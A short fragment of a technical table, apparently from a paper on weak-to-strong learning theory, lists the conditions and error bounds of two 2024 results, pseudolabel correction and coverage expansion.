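| Pseudolabel correction, 2024 | Students' consistent right answers in Good, above a share q | Bad | Disagrees or is inconsistent on at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of inputs | Wrong on less than half of the labelled inputs | D + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αρ/(1 − 2α) |
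| Coverage expansion, 2024 | Students' consistent mistakes and consistent right answers in Unlabelled, above a share q | Good for the mistakes, Bad for the right answers | D + ρ_U below c(1 − q − α) | Wrong on less than half of the labelled inputs, free to abstain on others | (1 + α/(1 − 2α))ρ_U + max{q, (D − cα)/(c(1 − 2α))} |
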